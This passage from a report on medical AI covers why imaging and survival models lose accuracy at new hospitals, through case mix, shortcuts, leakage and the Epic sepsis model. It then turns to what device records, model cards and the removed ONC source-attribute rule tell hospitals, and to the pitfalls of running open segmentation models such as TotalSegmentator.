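| Primary tumour | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Lymph nodes | 73.4% | 27.9% |

Performance fell more on lymph nodes, probably because they are smaller and stand out less from the tissue around them. The 27.9 percent comes from a stress test and does not predict how the model would do in an ordinary clinic. The team picked the most harmful disturbances and describes the result as a lower bound. The 18 disturbed scans also came from different patients than the 32 undisturbed ones. Spike noise and bias fields are typical faults of MRI, so a PET/CT scanner may rarely produce anything like them. The test was also internal, and Schanne and colleagues say the model still needs an external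 one.

### Case mix

Patients differ between hospitals. In Touchstone, the average Dice of the 19 models began to fall for patients in their fifties, and scores were significantly lower for cancer patients at Johns Hopkins than for other patients there. With 5,160 scans, even a small difference can be statistically significant. A cancer centre should still ask for separate results on cancer patients, because about 70 percent of the Johns Hopkins scans showed no abdominal tumour.

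Case mix usually matters more for survival models, because a patient's outlook can depend on facts that the model does not use. In the HECKTOR data that Schanne and colleagues used, 81 percent of training patients with a known HPV status were HPV-positive, but the hospital's survival model does not use HPV status. In the earlier example, the risk of death was 15 percent for HPV-positive patients and 45 percent for HPV-negative ones. If 80 percent of the training patients were HPV-positive, their average risk would be 21 percent. At a hospital where only 30 percent are HPV-positive, the average risk would be 36 percent, and the model would greatly underestimate it even with perfect scans and contours.

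Outcome rates can differ widely between hospitals. *Prediction of Distant Metastasis in Head and Neck Cancer Patients* (2025) tested a model at two outside centres. The cancer had spread in 7 of 23 patients at one centre and in 29 of 34 at the other. A model that applied the first centre's rate to the second would predict about 10 cases there instead of 29. The paper concludes that its model transfers reasonably well, but the second centre had only five patients without metastases, too few to measure the false alarm rate reliably.

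A model can rank patients from a new hospital about as well as it did in internal tests but give them poorly calibrated probabilities. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will be able to remove. On 174 external patients, its AUC of 0.78 was similar to the internal result, but it overestimated the chance of complete removal. The paper recommends recalibrating the model for each new institution.

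The ranking often gets worse too. *Predicting the prognosis of epithelial ovarian cancer patients* gives internal and external scores for the three models discussed earlier. *Clinically Interpretable Survival Risk Stratification in Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) cites the scores of a network that Ma and colleagues tested on HECKTOR 2022 data.

| Model | Cancer | Internal C-index | External C-index |
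|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | Ovarian | 0.715 | 0.672 |
| DeepHit | Ovarian | 0.712 | 0.661 |
| Random survival forest | Ovarian | 0.709 | 0.634 |
| DenseNet-based network | Head and neck | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The ovarian models scored almost the same on the internal test, so it was little help in predicting that the forest's performance would drop the most. However, performance does not always drop on new patients. *BRACHIO* reported a C-index of 0.658 for recurrence-free survival on HECKTOR's hidden test patients, some of them from new hospitals. This was similar to its cross-validation result.

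*Interpretable machine learning prognostication of gastroenteropancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* compared six survival models on Chinese and US patients, using 51,225 patients from SEER, a US cancer registry, as the external test group. Every model had a lower C-index on this group than on the internal test. DeepSurv had the highest external C-index, 0.740, and an ordinary Cox model had the lowest, 0.600. The Cox model's drop was also one of the smaller ones, so a small gap between internal and external scores doesn't mean a model is good.

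An earlier version of Jennings and colleagues' review, *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (2025), found that only five of 48 studies of microscope-slide survival models tested the full model on outside patients. The C-index in those tests ranged from 0.583 to 0.778.

### Contouring conventions

A segmentation model learns the contouring guideline used to label its training data, so its score can fall at a hospital that uses a different guideline, even when the scans and patients are similar.

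Touchstone's training scans came from 16 public datasets that labelled the aorta inconsistently. Bassi and colleagues found label errors in 32.4 percent of the aortas and reduced that share to 5.4 percent. They then retrained one of the models, ResEncL, on the corrected data. Its Dice score for the aorta rose from 0.81 to 0.88 at Johns Hopkins and from 0.74 to 0.84 in Basel. Correcting the kidney labels, of which only 2.6 percent had errors, made little difference. A few bad labels seem to do little harm, but widespread inconsistency can reduce accuracy as much as moving to a difficult new hospital.

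Survival models depend on definitions too, such as whether the tumour volume includes lymph nodes. A model that predicts "recurrence or death" will look badly calibrated at a hospital that counts only recurrences.

### Shortcuts

A neural network uses any feature of the training images that helps it predict the answer, even if the feature is unrelated to the disease. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes a warning from Yu and colleagues that X-ray markers or text burned into an image can reveal the diagnosis.

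A survival model can score well on pooled data just by recognising which hospital each patient came from. Suppose a developer pools 100 patients from a general hospital, where 20 die within two years, with 100 from a centre for advanced cancer, where 60 die. A network learns to tell the two hospitals apart by the shape of the scanner table. It gives all the general hospital's patients one risk score and all the cancer centre's patients a higher one. Its AUC across all 200 patients is 0.71, which would look respectable for a head and neck model, but within either hospital it is 0.50, no better than guessing.

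Cross-validation that mixes the two hospitals would not expose this problem, because the same scanner tables appear in the training and test images. Segmentation models gain less from such cues, since the shape of the table does not show where a tumour ends.

Testing at a third hospital would probably expose the shortcut, but a good external score does not rule out every problem. The largest improvement on external data in the Yu review came from a study that used a public breast ultrasound collection. The study attributed the improvement to very straightforward examples in the collection.

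### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that during training or testing, a model had access to information it would not have in real use. The simplest case is a patient whose scans are in both the training and the test data.

Public datasets make it easy to accidentally test a model on scans it was trained on. Bassi and colleagues describe how researchers added contours to the test scans of two older competitions and merged them into newer training collections. A model trained on those collections has therefore been trained on the test scans too. Touchstone nearly had the same problem, because 485 of the 1,228 public Basel scans were already in its training data. The organisers removed them and tested on the other 743. They also keep the Johns Hopkins scans private. A hospital could unknowingly make the same mistake by testing a commercial head and neck model on public HECKTOR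 scans that the manufacturer had used for training.

Leakage can also come through the inputs. A model that predicts an illness may use as an input a treatment that doctors start only once they suspect the illness. The model then seems to predict an illness that doctors already suspect. This leakage can be present at every hospital, so an external test may not reveal it, and testers have to check when each input became available.

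### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model analyses health records instead of scans, but researchers have tested it at many hospitals, and its history illustrates several ways a model can lose accuracy.

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The team measured an AUC of 0.63 across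 38,455 hospitalisations. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would not improve the AUC, which covers all thresholds, and the model would miss even more patients with sepsis.

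Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The tool's first version also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this may have been leakage.

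In a later study of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

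| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version of Epic's model performed better than the first at every site. Three of the four scores were within or above Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. But the thresholds differed so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

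The high scores at Emory and MetroHealth may partly reflect an easier task. Half of the patients there stayed about five hours or less, and it is easier to rank a very sick patient above someone who soon goes home than above another very sick patient. On Epic's advice, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

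A model's AUC also depends on whether each hospital stay counts once or every individual prediction counts. In another external test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by prediction. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Why one external test is not enough

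An external test provides evidence about the hospitals, patients and period it covered. Manufacturers and researchers often call a model "externally validated" as if this were a lasting property, but the label means little without those details. The Epic results are a strong argument against using it that way. The first version of the model had an AUC of 0.54 at one hospital and 0.84 at one of the sites where Wong and colleagues ran it alongside the second version. Both results can be correct, because the patients were different.

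The reply is that tests at varied sites show how much accuracy varies, which helps a hospital judge what to expect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the tests of the first sepsis model and obtained an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the average hospital. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs a prediction interval, which describes where the result at one new hospital is likely to fall:

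$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

For the nine hospitals, the mean $\bar{x}$ is 0.653 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.069. With $n = 9$, the multiplier $t$ is 2.31. The interval for a tenth hospital runs from about 0.49 to 0.82, so the model's performance there could be anywhere from useless to good. The interval is valid only if the tenth hospital resembles the other nine, which belonged to the same network.

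Performance can vary by a similar amount even when the average is good. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had an average AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own results imply. But in one study of seven hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

Several varied tests are much more informative than one. A hospital can use them to reject a model that does badly almost everywhere. But when the interval is as wide as it was for the sepsis model, only a local test can show whether the model works at that hospital.

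### Making models work in more places

Developers often try to solve the problem by training on data from more hospitals, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that the size of the development dataset and the number of institutions it came from had no significant effect on external accuracy, although earlier research had found that larger datasets help. In Touchstone, every model was trained on scans from the same 76 hospitals, yet their average Dice scores in Basel ranged from 0.29 to 0.83 before the label corrections. Varied data may be necessary, but model design and image preparation also matter.

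Augmentation makes training images more varied by randomly altering them, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast. Schanne and colleagues recommend training on simulated spike noise and bias fields to make their model more robust, but they did not test whether this works. Their network had already trained on CT images with added blur and ordinary noise. Blur did little harm in the stress test, which fits the idea that such training helps, but ghosting also did little harm, and the network had not trained on it.

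Adaptation adjusts a model to the hospitals where it will be used. Roca, Daouairi and colleagues (2026), in *ISLA*, tested a way to do this without any new contours. They built a model that outlines strokes on brain MRI and adapted one version of it with 1,505 unlabelled scans from 20 French hospitals. The method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student's training minimises

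$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term measures the student's errors on the original labelled scans. The second, scaled by $\gamma$, measures how much the student's and teacher's predictions differ on the unlabelled French scans. The student and teacher receive the same scan with different changes in brightness and contrast, so the student learns to draw the same contour regardless of those changes. After each training step, the teacher's weights move towards the student's, by 0.1 percent of the difference for most of the training.

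On 590 other patients from the same French hospitals, the adapted version did significantly better than the unadapted one on Dice, boundary distance, volume error and lesion detection. A standard method, nnU-Net, had beaten the unadapted version on Dice and volume error in the internal test, so a developer choosing by those scores would have picked nnU-Net. On the French patients, however, nnU-Net had larger volume errors than the unadapted version, and the adapted version beat it on both measures.

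In 28 cases that two radiologists had outlined, all the models, including the adapted one, agreed with the reference less well than the radiologists agreed with each other. If the student and teacher models both miss a small lesion, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. The adaptation also used unlabelled scans from the test hospitals, so the results do not show how the adapted model would perform at a hospital that supplied none.

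Local tuning may also have helped Epic's second sepsis model, but the company changed the type of model at the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to tuning alone. If a survival model still ranks patients well by risk at a new hospital, recalibration is a simpler fix. However, it requires known outcomes from local patients, whereas Roca and colleagues needed only scans.

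## What the documentation tells a hospital

A local test takes staff time and patients whose outcomes are already known, so a hospital usually decides from the documents whether a model is worth testing at all. For the PET/CT contouring model, the documents would have to answer these questions:

| Subject | What the hospital needs to know |
|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | Which cancers, patients and scans is the model for, and which does the manufacturer rule out? |
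| Training population | How many patients, from which hospitals and years, at what stages? What share were HPV-positive? |
| Scanners | Which makes, voxel sizes and scanning protocols? |
| Reference standard | Who drew the contours, under which guideline, and did they include lymph nodes? |
| External results | How many patients from other hospitals, how many missed lesions, and how wide is the confidence interval? |
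| Known failures | Does the model miss small nodes, or fail near dental metal or after surgery? |
| Version | Which version did the testers use, and is it the one on sale? |

A result reported without its uncertainty can mislead a purchasing committee. A model that finds 18 of 20 lymph nodes has a recall of 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. If it finds 180 of 200, the recall is the same, but the interval narrows to about 85 to 94 percent. The committee also needs to know which version was tested, because the manufacturer may have retrained the network since then, and the published figures apply only to the tested version.

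### A good and a bad intended-use statement

A manufacturer could describe the contouring model like this:

> AI-powered software that supports clinicians in assessing head and neck cancer on medical images.

Or like this:

> This model drafts contours of the primary tumour and affected lymph nodes on FDG-PET/CT scans taken before treatment, in adults with throat cancer. A radiation oncologist must check and edit every contour before using it to plan radiotherapy. The model is not for patients who have had neck surgery or radiotherapy, for CT without PET, or for measuring tumour volume.

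The vague statement leaves most practical decisions to the user. A doctor could reasonably run the software on a CT without PET, on a 15-year-old, or on a woman whose cancer has come back after radiotherapy and who has extensive scar tissue in her neck. "Assessing" could mean planning radiotherapy, looking for missed nodes or judging whether a tumour has shrunk, and each use needs different evidence. The statement also leaves open whether anyone has to check the contour.

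The specific statement settles all of these cases. It also rules out the hospital's plan to pass the tumour volume to a survival model, so the hospital would have to ask the manufacturer for evidence about volumes or find another product. With the vague statement, the hospital might not notice the problem until the 18.4 millilitre volume was already in the notes of the man with the tongue tumour.

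This statement also determines which device rules apply, so a manufacturer may word it for legal reasons that have little to do with helping the buyer.

### Instructions for use and public device records

| Document | Who writes it | What a hospital can usually learn | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Manufacturer | Intended use, warnings, required inputs | Detailed test results |
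| 510(k) summary | Manufacturer, for the FDA | Intended use, predicate, outline of the tests | Patients' characteristics, training data |
| EU device record | Manufacturer | Name, risk class, certificate | Test results |
| Research paper | Researchers, sometimes with the manufacturer | Methods and accuracy | Whether the product on sale is the same version |
| Model card | Developer | Purpose, data and limits in one place | Independent checks |
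| Dataset card | Whoever collected the data | Scanners, patients, who drew the contours | How well any model works |

The instructions for use are the most practical of these documents because they come with the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to state the device's intended purpose, patients and users, its performance and any remaining risks. Many manufacturers send them only to customers, so a hospital that is still choosing a product has to ask for them. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices, the instructions for high-risk systems will also have to include accuracy figures and the known circumstances in which the system may become unsafe.

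Anyone can read a 510(k) summary on the FDA's website. It describes the device, its predicate and the tests that support the comparison, but it can give little detail about those tests. Suppose a summary reports a mean Dice of 0.85 on 150 scans from several American hospitals. A hospital couldn't tell from this whether any of the scanners resembled its own or how many small nodes the model missed. Instead of publishing a summary, a manufacturer may promise to send the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who requests it.

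*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices and is the source of the earlier figure on randomised trials. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly the same devices.

| Information | Share of summaries that give it | Audit |
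|---|---|---|
| Study design | 53% | Lin and colleagues |
| Size of the training sample | 47% | Lin and colleagues |
| Demographic information | 4.5% | Lin and colleagues |
| Age of the patients | 18% | Muralidharan and colleagues |
| Race or ethnicity | 3.6% | Muralidharan and colleagues |

The audits' findings on demographics seem to conflict, since 18 percent of summaries give age, which is demographic information. Lin and colleagues probably required more than an age range. By either count, a hospital usually can't tell from the summary whether the tested patients resembled its own.

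*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 kinds of information about the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 points. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA and its partner agencies published principles for machine learning in 2021. All three audits cover only what manufacturers published.

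European records contain even less about testing. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, mainly lists each product, its manufacturer and its certificate. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The contouring model is probably in class IIb, so it would not need one.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) assessed the public information about 14 CE-marked radiology products in class IIb. They searched manufacturers' websites, research papers and EUDAMED, then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point if the information was fully available and half a point if it was partly available. The median product scored 29.1 percent of the possible points, and scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent. Training data and limits on use were among the largest gaps. Some questions concerned ethics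 and data protection, so a low score does not always mean that clinical information was missing. But scores vary enough for a hospital to treat transparency as one way of choosing between products.

### Research papers and their reporting guidelines

Research papers fill part of the gap. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 66 percent of 173 CE-marked radiology products, up from 36 percent of 100 products in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. Even when a product has a paper, the paper may not cover what a hospital needs to know.

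Researchers who develop or test a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting guideline that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 to replace a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. They should report the source and dates of the data, the treatments patients received, the definition of the outcome, how they handled missing data, and the model's accuracy with confidence intervals. They should also provide enough of the model for someone else to calculate its predictions, which for the hospital's survival model would include the baseline survival $S_0(t)$.

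CLAIM is a checklist for AI studies of medical images. Mongan, Moy and Kahn published it in 2020 with 42 items, and a 2024 update has 44. It suits the contouring model better because it covers the qualifications of the people who drew the reference contours and how much they disagreed. It also includes an analysis of the cases in which the model failed. The update recommends "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", and "internal testing" and "external testing" instead of the ambiguous word "validation".

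Researchers often leave out checklist items. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 against the original TRIPOD checklist. The median study reported 38.7 percent of the items, and only about 5 percent of studies specified the model fully. Those studies are old, and the original checklist did not fit machine learning well, but most of the 2023 studies that Whittle and colleagues reviewed had a similar gap.

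Adherence to CLAIM looks better. *Deep learning in knee imaging* (Si, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) scored 36 studies and found an average of 27.9 points out of 42. The two results are not directly comparable because the checklists have different items and scoring rules. A total can also hide the omission that matters most to a particular reader. For example, a paper could score 40 out of 42 and still leave out who drew the contours.

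A study can be fully reported and still be weak. If researchers state clearly that they tested a model on 12 patients from their own hospital, they have met the reporting requirement, and the reader knows not to rely on the result.

### Model cards and dataset cards

A model card is a short document that gives the main facts about a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with sections on intended use, training and test data, performance in different groups, and limitations. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), which covers how people collected and labelled the data and what it is suitable for.

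Saeed and colleagues' description of their head and neck collection works as a dataset card, from which a hospital can learn how each contributing centre produced its contours. A developer who trained a model on the collection would need to report in a separate model card which of the centres' scans were used for training, how the model performed and what happened when it failed.

Developers generally write their own model cards, and nobody has to check them. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, completed the section on training far more often than those on evaluation and limitations. Most of these models have nothing to do with medicine, but the pattern is unhelpful for a hospital, which can do little with details of how a model was trained if it doesn't know where the model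 fails.

### The American rule on source attributes

Since January 2025, many American hospitals have had a right to documentation similar to a model card for some of their predictive tools. The right comes from the rules for health-record software rather than device law. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for such software, and more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

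ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to describe each predictive tool they supplied under 31 headings, or "source attributes". These included the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and its training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the descriptions had to be in plain language and accessible to users from the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists further attributes: who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks.

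The headings cover most of what the hospital wants to know about its survival model. According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health-information professionals, the headings were meant to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. But HTI-1 did not require developers to test their tools externally, and a developer with no external result could say that the information was unavailable.

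The definition of a predictive tool covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions with a prediction, classification or recommendation (*Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations*, 2024). Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* gives the example of software that predicts whether an image contains a malignant tumour.

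The duty to provide source attributes depended more on who supplied the tool than on what it did. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied if the developer of the certified software had explicitly offered or provided the tool to its customers, even if another company had made it. If the hospital's health-record company supplied the survival model, it had to provide the source attributes. If the hospital bought the same model separately and connected it to the health record on its own, the health-record company had no such duty. The contouring model would normally run in radiotherapy software, which is outside the programme unless a certified developer supplies it.

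### Why ONC removed it

In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the duty, and it published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, although a few parts begin on 1 January 2027. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HTI-5 removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. The decision-support criterion remains in a reduced form. Developers no longer have to provide source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so dropping the cards must save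 less.

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 29 December. Software developers had told the agency that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while treating patients. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when deciding whether to use a tool.

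When ONC introduced the duty, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and no public evidence that they had led a hospital to test an algorithm on its own patients or remove a poor one.

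Developers also objected that the duty was unfair because it applied to certified health-record companies but not to the many other companies selling similar tools. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. The proposal also cited harm to innovation and a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC repeated its argument in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards, and added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms and did not mention the cards.

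*Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters argued that the card's main readers had always been the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety, rather than clinicians. Those teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the results. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

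The commenters have the better argument about who needs the information. A radiation oncologist seeing a patient has no reason to read about a model's training data, just as a doctor writing a prescription rarely looks up the drug's trials. A committee may read the card only once, but that reading can decide whether hundreds of patients receive the model's predictions. Counting how often clinicians open the card would capture almost none of this effect.

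ONC's evidence is also weak. Hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year when the agency made its proposal, a short time to buy a tool, evaluate it and publish the results. No one had to record who read them. The information about clinicians came from the companies that had to pay for the cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance for academic medical centres, gives some sign of institutional use. It requires the attributes when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool, and reports that the rule led several major centres to adopt model cards as their format. This shows that hospitals wanted the information, but not that it led to better decisions.

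But HTI-1 had flaws. It required developers to make the information available to users of the software, and a purchasing committee needs it before the hospital has the software. It also left out tools that hospitals bought elsewhere and allowed developers to leave external results blank. ONC could have fixed the first flaw by requiring developers to send the information to prospective buyers, which would have taken little extra work once they had written it.

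The argument that the FDA can take over is weakest for models like the hospital's survival estimate. If the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against such a model, there will be no 510(k) summary, and the agency will not check the developer's plain-language account before the software goes on sale. The nondiscrimination rule covers unfair treatment of protected groups, so a model could overestimate everyone's survival by ten percentage points without breaking it. After 28 December, a hospital that wants to know how its health-record company's survival model was tested will have to ask the company and get the answer written into the contract.

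## Reusing published models and building them in-house

A hospital that finds no suitable product can download a published model or train its own. It then has the code and often the weights, which buyers of commercial software rarely see. But it also takes on the manufacturer's work of making the model run correctly and measuring its accuracy, and it becomes legally responsible for the model.

### Three free downloads and their terms

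nnU-Net, from the German Cancer Research Center, is a program for training segmentation networks, not a finished model. The user supplies labelled scans. nnU-Net measures their size, voxel spacing and intensities, uses these to choose the settings of a U-Net, and trains it. The hospital could use it to build a PET/CT tumour model from its own contours.

TotalSegmentator, from University Hospital Basel, is a finished model trained with nnU-Net. Its main CT version outlines 117 organs, bones, muscles and vessels. It could outline healthy structures near a throat tumour, but not the tumour itself.

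nnInteractive, which the German centre released in 2025, is a foundation model, meaning one trained on data broad enough for many later tasks. It outlines whatever the user marks with a click, box or scribble, known as a prompt. Many such models descend from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained on 11 million everyday images. Noh and Lee, in *A narrative review of foundation models for medical image segmentation*, describe its three parts: one converts the image into numerical features, another does the same for the prompt, and a third combines the two into a mask. MedSAM is a version of SAM with further training on medical images. nnInteractive has a different design, in which the prompt enters a convolutional network as extra channels beside the scan.

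| | nnU-Net | TotalSegmentator | nnInteractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital downloads | Training code | Code and trained weights | Code and trained weights |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Apache 2.0 for the main model; some extra models need a separate licence | Apache 2.0 for the code; non-commercial licence for the weights |
| Position on clinical use | No warranty | Developers say it is not a medical device or meant for clinical use | No warranty |
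| Does device clearance cover the free download? | No | No | No |

A company can build a regulated product on any of these models if the licence allows it. The clearance or CE mark then covers that version of the company's product, but not the free download, even if both contain the same network.

An open licence gives the copyright holder's permission to use a model, but it does not change the hospital's obligations under medical device law. Apache 2.0 lets a hospital run TotalSegmentator on every patient, but doing so would go against its developers' stated purpose. nnInteractive's weights have a non-commercial licence, and it may be unclear whether a hospital that charges for treatment counts as non-commercial. The hospital should settle that with the rights holder before starting months of testing.

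### From the download to a correct contour

A downloaded model can run without an error message and still produce wrong results, usually because the local scans are fed to it in a different form from the training scans.

Incorrect voxel spacing is a common cause of wrong tumour volumes. TotalSegmentator's standard version resamples CT scans to voxels 1.5 millimetres wide, or 3.375 cubic millimetres each, so the 18.4-millilitre tumour of the man in the running example fills about 5,450 voxels. If the hospital's own script assumes voxels of one cubic millimetre, it calculates a volume of only 5.5 millilitres. The contour on the screen still looks correct, but the error raises the man's estimated chance of surviving two years from 71 to 81 percent under the illustrative Cox model used earlier.

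Intensity scaling can go wrong too. Scanners store CT values as whole numbers, with two constants for converting them to Hounsfield units:

$$\text{HU} = \text{slope} \times \text{stored value} + \text{intercept}$$

The intercept is often −1024. If the loading code leaves it out, water reaches the network with a value of 1,024, which is typical of solid bone, instead of 0.

PET models often expect the standardized uptake value (SUV), which adjusts the measured radioactivity for the patient's weight and the injected dose:

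$$\text{SUV} = \frac{\text{activity per gram of tissue} \times \text{body weight}}{\text{injected dose}}$$

If a tumour measures 20,000 becquerels per gram in an 80-kilogram man, and 250 million becquerels of the dose remain at the time of the scan, the SUV is 6.4. Without conversion to SUV, a network trained on a fixed SUV scale would receive 20,000 instead of 6.4. nnU-Net by default rescales each PET image by its own average and spread, so skipping the conversion would do no harm. The hospital therefore needs to know which scaling the developer used.

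Image formats also differ in whether the first voxel in a row is on the patient's left or right. If the software ignores this, a network that outlines the salivary glands may label the left gland as the right. The contour still fits the gland, so a clinician who checks only its shape will not notice the error. If the error occurs when the software saves the mask, the contour can end up on the wrong side of the neck.

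A segmentation mask stores each structure as a number, and software needs the right list of labels to identify the structure. Label 7 was the aorta in TotalSegmentator's first version and is the pancreas in the second. The developers published the new list, but an old script that measures "label 7" would still run after the update and measure the pancreas instead of the aorta. The hospital can prevent this by keeping to one version and having scripts look structures up by name.

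Some developers release the weights without the code that prepares the scans, and a description such as "we normalised the images" is too vague to reproduce the steps. nnU-Net saves the preparation settings alongside the weights. SAM-Med3D, another promptable model, needs more work from the user. To test it in *On the Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models Against Imprecise Visual Prompts*, Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026) had to resample each scan to 1.5-millimetre voxels, cut out a cube 128 voxels (19 centimetres) wide around the organ and rescale the intensities. If a hospital whose scans have 3-millimetre voxels skipped the resampling, the cube would cover 38 centimetres and every organ would appear at half its usual width.

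Published scores can also come from a different version of a model than the one a hospital installs. *The segmentation evolution continues*, a collection of abstracts from the European Society of Radiology's congress, reports that a team from Athens and Heraklion compared TotalSegmentator with MRSegmentator on MRI scans of about 1,600 people. Both averaged a Dice score above 0.90 for most abdominal organs, and MRSegmentator's scores were 4 to 28 percent higher. But the team used TotalSegmentator's coarser 3-millimetre version, which may account for some of the difference.

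A hospital can catch these errors by running the model on a scan for which the developer has published the output. If the hospital can't reproduce that output, something in its setup is wrong. This check doesn't measure accuracy on new patients, which requires scans that weren't in the model's training data. For foundation models, that practically rules out public data, so a hospital's own unpublished scans are safer. nnInteractive's developers trained it on more than 120 datasets, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to choose a test collection that was absent from the training data of the exact weights they used.

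### When the result depends on the prompt

The accuracy of a promptable model depends partly on the person using it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this on 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled structures. They prompted nnInteractive and SAM-Med3D with rough masks made by shrinking, enlarging or shifting the expert contour.

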